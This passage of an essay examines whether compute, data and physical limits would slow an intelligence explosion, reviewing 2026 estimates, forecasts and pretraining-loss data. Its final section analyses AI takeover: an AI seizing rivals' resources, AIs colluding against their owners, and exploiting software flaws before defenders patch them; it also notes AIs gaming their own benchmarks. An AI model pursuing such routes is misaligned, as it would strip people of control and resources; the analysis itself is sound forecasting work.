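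Amodei accepts that other inputs hold intelligence back in the short run. *Machines of Loving Grace* lists five limits: the slow pace of the physical world, missing data, systems too complex to predict, human laws and habits, and the laws of physics. He expects intelligence to eventually find ways around all but the last. An AI might design cell tests that replace animal tests or help improve the clinical trial system. Thought cannot replace Kelly's particle accelerator, but Amodei thinks an AI might build a bigger one. In the formula, the cell tests raise σ and the accelerator raises *R*.

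Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, expect human habits and institutions to change slowly. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they distinguish between inventing methods, building products and changing how people work, and think the whole process will take decades. American factory owners could buy electricity from the 1880s but gained little from it until the 1920s, after they had redesigned their buildings and reorganised the work.

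This example fits a hospital or a steelworks better than a company whose AIs manage other AIs, since software can change how it works in a day. In 2026, millions of people connected personal agents to their accounts within weeks. But connecting an account is far easier than rebuilding a factory, and the shortages in *R* are worst in the physical economy.

Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, who both worked at the research group Epoch AI, object to the phrase "intelligence explosion" because it names only one of many inputs. In a 2025 conversation with Patel, they compared it to calling the Industrial Revolution an explosion of horsepower, when farming, transport, finance and law also changed. They still expect the final effect to be large. In a 2023 review of the arguments, they found it plausible that AI able to do most human work could make the world economy grow about ten times as fast, mainly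 because companies can manufacture more AI workers but not more people. They expect *I* and *R* to rise together, so they look for the change across the whole economy rather than inside one laboratory.

In *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar describe how *R* might grow rapidly. At first, AI would direct human workers, which they think could raise physical output about tenfold within a few years. Robots would then build factories that make more robots, and with present technology the whole system could double about once a year. Very small machines might eventually copy themselves in days or weeks. If Davidson and Hadshar are right about the annual doubling, even a low elasticity would delay a superintelligence by only a few years. Their estimate assumes that mines, power stations and suppliers of specialised parts keep up. If production of one necessary part took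 three years to double, manufacturers would have to wait for it, redesign their products to do without it, or find another supplier.

Industry cannot keep doubling forever. The sun delivers about 173,000 terawatts to the Earth, roughly 9,000 times the 19 or so terawatts humanity uses. If energy use grew in step with industry, it would reach that limit after about 13 doublings. This is a real cap, but it is too high to reassure people worried about AI power.

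### Computing power as a limit on AI research

Kelly argued correctly in 2017 that inventing new minds is itself an experimental science. AI researchers test an idea by training a model with it and measuring the result. This takes many chips, so computing power is the *R* of AI research. In a "software-only" intelligence explosion, AIs would have to keep finding better ways to use a fixed stock of chips. If σ is below one for this work, the AIs will have far more ideas than they can test, and the explosion will fizzle out.

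Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure σ for this case. Their inputs were cognitive labour, meaning the thinking that researchers do, and computing power for research. In their model, the quality of algorithms, *A*, improves at the rate

θ·*A*^φ·*F*^λ,

where θ is a constant and *F* is research effort, which the two inputs produce together. The exponent φ shows whether improvements get easier or harder to find as algorithms get better. The exponent λ, which is at most one, allows for the waste when many researchers work at once. If σ is above one, an explosion requires φ + λ to exceed one, which Whitfill and Wu consider possible on the mixed evidence available. If σ is below one, *F* has a ceiling that no number of AI researchers can lift, so φ alone has to exceed one. But then a fixed number of human researchers could set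 off an explosion without AI, which they find fairly implausible.

They gathered figures on staff, pay and the price of computing at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, 27 observations in all. Computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay in those years. The more a company shifted towards computing in response, the higher σ must be. They estimated σ at 2.58, which would mean that thinking can easily replace computing power.

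Whitfill and Wu then counted experiments instead of raw computing power. When a company's best model grows tenfold, a test at nearly full size needs ten times as much computing power, so ten times as many research chips can run no more such tests than before. On this measure, they estimated σ at −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their economic model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A true value of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

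The two estimates are so far apart that they leave the question open, and the data are poor. Whitfill and Wu had to assume that every company always used a third as much computing for research as for training, a ratio that comes from a news report about OpenAI in 2024. The exact ratio does not affect the results if it stayed constant, but they warn that the estimate based on experiments could be badly wrong if the ratio changed a lot over the years. By another estimate, OpenAI used 90 per cent of its research and development computing in 2024 for experiments and only 10 per cent for final training runs.

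That estimate appears in a review by Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. To judge whether AI progress could keep speeding up without more people or chips, they use a method that doesn't require knowing σ. They multiply how much algorithms gain from more research effort, how much research effort gains from more capable AI, and how much AI's capabilities gain from better algorithms. If the product is above one, the acceleration sustains itself. They measure capabilities on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests. For the acceleration to sustain itself, they calculate, each extra point on the index would have to make AI research at least 15 per cent more productive. Engineers' reports of how much AI helps them imply about 9 per cent per point since coding agents appeared. That figure has been rising, so they do not rule out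 a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

The review also gives reasons why an acceleration might not last. AI may improve some steps of training and not others. A program that already uses half of a chip's capacity can at most double its efficiency. AI may also get better at optimising its own training, where a computer can check the result, without improving as much at work that needs data from the outside world. Cunningham's team found no data on how much computing AI companies use to run AI researchers.

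In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), better technology lets each chip do more AI research and shrinks the share of tasks that only people can do. Because the tasks complement one another, running more copies of an AI is not enough for an explosion if people still have to do some of the tasks. The model deliberately leaves out shortages of computing power for experiments, so it doesn't show whether a lack of chips would stop an explosion that people no longer held back.

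In practice, the supply of chips is growing. One estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite has the total stock growing about 3.3 times a year, or doubling every seven months. Better AI brings in more revenue, which pays for more chips, although shortages of electricity or capital could slow this growth. In a note on the work published by METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, two of its researchers found the evidence for any single bottleneck less than overwhelming and could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

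The largest training runs also take time, three to four months each by outside estimates. A company that had to finish one before planning the next could do only three or four a year, however fast its AIs thought. But runs can overlap, and small experiments can often predict what a large run will do, so less of the work has to be done in sequence than in this example.

### Has AI research already sped up?

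On 22 November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the pretraining loss of the company's models since GPT-3.5, which OpenAI would previously have kept private, in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki 2026). Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. The loss measures how badly the model predicts text it has not seen, so lower is better. Pachocki wanted AI companies to use the figure to agree on limits to their progress.

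Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, used OpenAI's data on 13 models, which the company tested on its own computer code, to calculate that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast. According to Huxiu's *OpenAI首席科学家称深度学习研究或于2027年前后出现「雪崩式」加速* (2026), GPT-4 had a loss of about 0.91, and OpenAI's models began to produce a run of groundbreaking results in mathematics at about 0.76. That fall would have taken nearly seven years at the old rate but takes about one at the new rate. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, thinks research on AI could speed up like an avalanche around 2027.

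We would expect a faster fall if AI had begun to speed up its own development, but it has other possible causes. gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform*, a LessWrong post, that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then solved the problem. On this account, the jump is a one-off, because around March 2026 OpenAI could apply two years of ordinary human research at once, in several larger training runs one after another, on chips it already had.

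OpenAI's data fit gw's explanation well. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have nearly the same loss, though they came out almost three years apart. Progress in those years came mostly from later stages of training and from models that reason before they answer. The same post reports that Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, suspects the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement, though its author doubts this. If gw is right, the fall in loss should slow down once OpenAI has caught up. If AI is causing the fall, it should continue through 2027 and get steeper for a given number of chips.

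Loss also leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models practise tasks and receive rewards for success. Kaplan (2026) made this point in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* when he published Anthropic's own curve on 4 December. Models learn much of their science and programming ability through reinforcement learning, so loss alone could miss a faster acceleration or a new bottleneck.

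Anthropic provides the most direct evidence that AI speeds up AI research. METR spent three months inside the company and concluded that its progress on well-defined tasks was about twice as fast as a year earlier, and that AI probably caused most of the increase. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running page on LessWrong, the pseudonymous writer proposes a simpler cause. Anthropic may have started training its models to reason on a large scale a year after OpenAI did. OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast when it made that change in 2024, and nobody credited that speedup to AI doing research. Anthropic's models sped up by about the same amount in late 2025.

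### Forecasts in November 2026

In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (13 November 2026), Patel says he has changed his mind about when superintelligence will arrive. Earlier in the year he would have put it at least most of a decade away. He now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, perhaps within months, and the best human experts in every field by 2030. The essay is about how soon the intelligence will arrive, and in it he does not withdraw his argument from May that intelligence is not the same as power.

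The mathematical proofs of 2026 were a major reason for the change. Patel thinks AI research suits present systems even better than mathematics does, because mathematicians want to understand why something is true, while an AI company mainly wants a training method that works. He argues that researchers could have invented the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, two years earlier by connecting existing ideas. Like Anissimov's hot-air balloons, this example relies on hindsight, since people in 2015 could see many plausible combinations of ideas and did not know which one would matter.

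Testing a combination also takes more computing power than checking a proof, because a researcher has to train a model to find out whether a training method works. AI research has clear feedback, as mathematics does, but needs chips to get it.

Cindy Wu, one of Patel's critics, objected that the hard part of AI research is defining a good measure of progress. Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being reliable once people aim for it, and an AI that improves its own scores may learn to exploit the tests. *The Goodhart Singularity* makes the related argument that skills need practice in the world. Patel replied in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026) that researchers can already choose measures that are hard to fake, such as pretraining loss on unseen text, the speed at which an AI masters a new video game, or the number of open mathematical problems it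 solves. He also argued that general advances show up on many measures at once, as the transformer did, though its inventors were trying to improve translation.

His measures work well for skills that a computer can test, but they would be much less useful for judging whether an AI can run a factory or win a government's trust, because each attempt is slow and no score records the result. Patel says that GPT-6 can solve million-dollar mathematics problems but still cannot edit his videos. He expects faster AI research to remove such gaps, but that requires the improvements to carry over to skills for which the companies have little data.

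Data may be the scarce input that matters most. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models on every combination of the public model designs and public datasets from 2019 to 2025. Better data cut the computing power needed for a given test result by a factor of 12, and better designs by a factor of 3.7. Patel attributes most of the gain from data to better ways of filtering text and generating artificial text, work that machine-learning researchers can do without expertise in the text's subject. Automated researchers could test such methods quickly. But the experiments used very small models, and Patel and Han warn that careful filtering may matter less for large ones. If AI companies run short of text, they will depend on artificial data, and the study did not test its value for large models.

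Nathan Lambert, who writes about language models, expects engineering to speed up greatly but does not reach Patel's conclusion. In *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*, Lambert (2026) thinks models will surpass people at programming large clusters of chips within a few years. He argues that this will make experiments much easier but will not make the models dramatically different in kind.

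On 27 November Patel published *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a discussion between Erdil, who now works at Google DeepMind, and Kokotajlo (Patel, 2026). Erdil said they disagreed mainly about the software-only explosion, in which AIs get far more out of a fixed pool of chips and data. He thought the evidence too weak to expect one, and gave it a 10 to 20 per cent chance over the next three years. According to Patel, Erdil sees about a 20 per cent chance that AI will outperform every human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo puts it above 50 per cent. Erdil's median date for automating all work is 2040. Kokotajlo thinks it slightly more likely than not that AI companies will fully automate AI research in 2027.

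Both men agreed that their figures were not very far apart. Erdil has stressed bottlenecks for years, yet he gives a roughly 20% chance to the outcome they are supposed to prevent.

### Output and power

Power depends on what other people can do, so a cap on output does not necessarily cap power. Suppose again that an AI has *I* = 10⁶, *R* = 0.01 and σ = ½, and that everyone's resources double each year. A rival whose intelligence stays at 1 soon gains little from extra resources, and its output approaches a ceiling of 2. The AI overtakes that rival after about six and a half years, although it never has more than a hundredth of the rival's resources. But if the rival also has AI with *I* = 10⁶, its output stays about a hundred times as high as the first AI's for as long as resources remain the scarce input.

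The AI could catch up with its less intelligent rival much sooner by taking the rival's resources than by growing its own, because taking them lowers the rival's output as well as raising the AI's. If it gained control of about 37 per cent of the rival's resources at the start, the two would immediately be level.

Much therefore depends on whether people have AI of their own. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that human abilities come largely from technology, so people who use AI as a tool need not fall behind. Their argument requires these tools to keep working for the people who use them. If AIs around the world worked together, as Karnofsky assumed in his takeover story, a rival that owned a million units of intelligence could not rely on any of them.

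Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and helped invent the method of training AI on human feedback, argues in *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026) that even a system trained entirely inside a data centre could leave humans very little chance of competing with or controlling it. He gives a one in three chance that, without a slowdown, a superintelligence able to overthrow the government will exist within a year. If he is right, an AI can use software to get the practice that critics consider necessary, or get it after gaining control of machines.

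A modest lead can be decisive in a direct contest. In 1916 the engineer Frederick Lanchester modelled battles in which every soldier can fire at every enemy. In his equations, a side's strength grows with the square of its numbers. If one army has twice as many equally good soldiers as the other and both fight to the end, the larger army wins and loses only about 13 per cent of its men. So even if shortages limited an AI to doubling its output, that might be enough to defeat rivals with the same resources but no comparable intelligence.

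A long lead has not always been enough to dominate a rival. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 until the Soviet Union tested its own in August 1949. It did not impose its will on the Soviet Union in those four years, partly because it did not want another war and partly because it had few bombs, about 13 in 1947. A rival's ability to retaliate also weakens Lanchester's result, since a government that can destroy a few cities may deter an opponent that would certainly win a war.

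A lead over rivals is more useful if its holder can act on it without building something first. An AI that needed new weapons would have to stay ahead for years while it built factories, and other countries could copy the design or attack in the meantime. If it could instead exploit a flaw in widely used software, it would need the lead only until defenders fixed the flaw.
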